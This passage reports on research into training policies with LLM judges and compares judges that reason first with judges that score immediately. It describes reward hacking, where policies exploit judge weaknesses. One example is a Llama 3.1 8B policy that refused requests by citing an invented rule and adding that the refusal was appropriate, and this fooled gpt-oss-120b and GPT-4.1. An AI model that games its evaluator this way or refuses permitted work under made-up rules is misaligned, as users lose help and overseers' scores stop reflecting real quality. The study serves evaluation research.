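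Policies trained on the immediate scores earned more and more reward from their own judge, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell. Policies trained with judges that reasoned first scored highly with both their own judge and gpt-oss-120b. Before any policy was trained on them, the two kinds of judge had agreed with gpt-oss-120b to a similar extent. Tests like that of Tripathi and colleagues therefore call for caution, because a judge's performance on a fixed set of answers may not predict what happens when training rewards a policy for exploiting the judge's weaknesses.

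When Liu and colleagues repeated the training with judges that compared two answers, gpt-oss-120b again gave much higher ratings to policies trained with judges that reasoned first. They designed the study to compare kinds of judge, so it offers little evidence on which protocol a policy exploits more.

The high scores came partly from exploitation. One policy, trained from the small model Llama 3.1 8B on single scores, had learned to refuse requests. Its refusals cited an invented rule that the request had supposedly broken, then added an assessment that refusing was appropriate. This worked on gpt-oss-120b, and also on GPT-4.1 when it judged by comparing answers. On the creative writing part of a newer version of ArenaHard, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash, a far more capable model, about 90% of the time.
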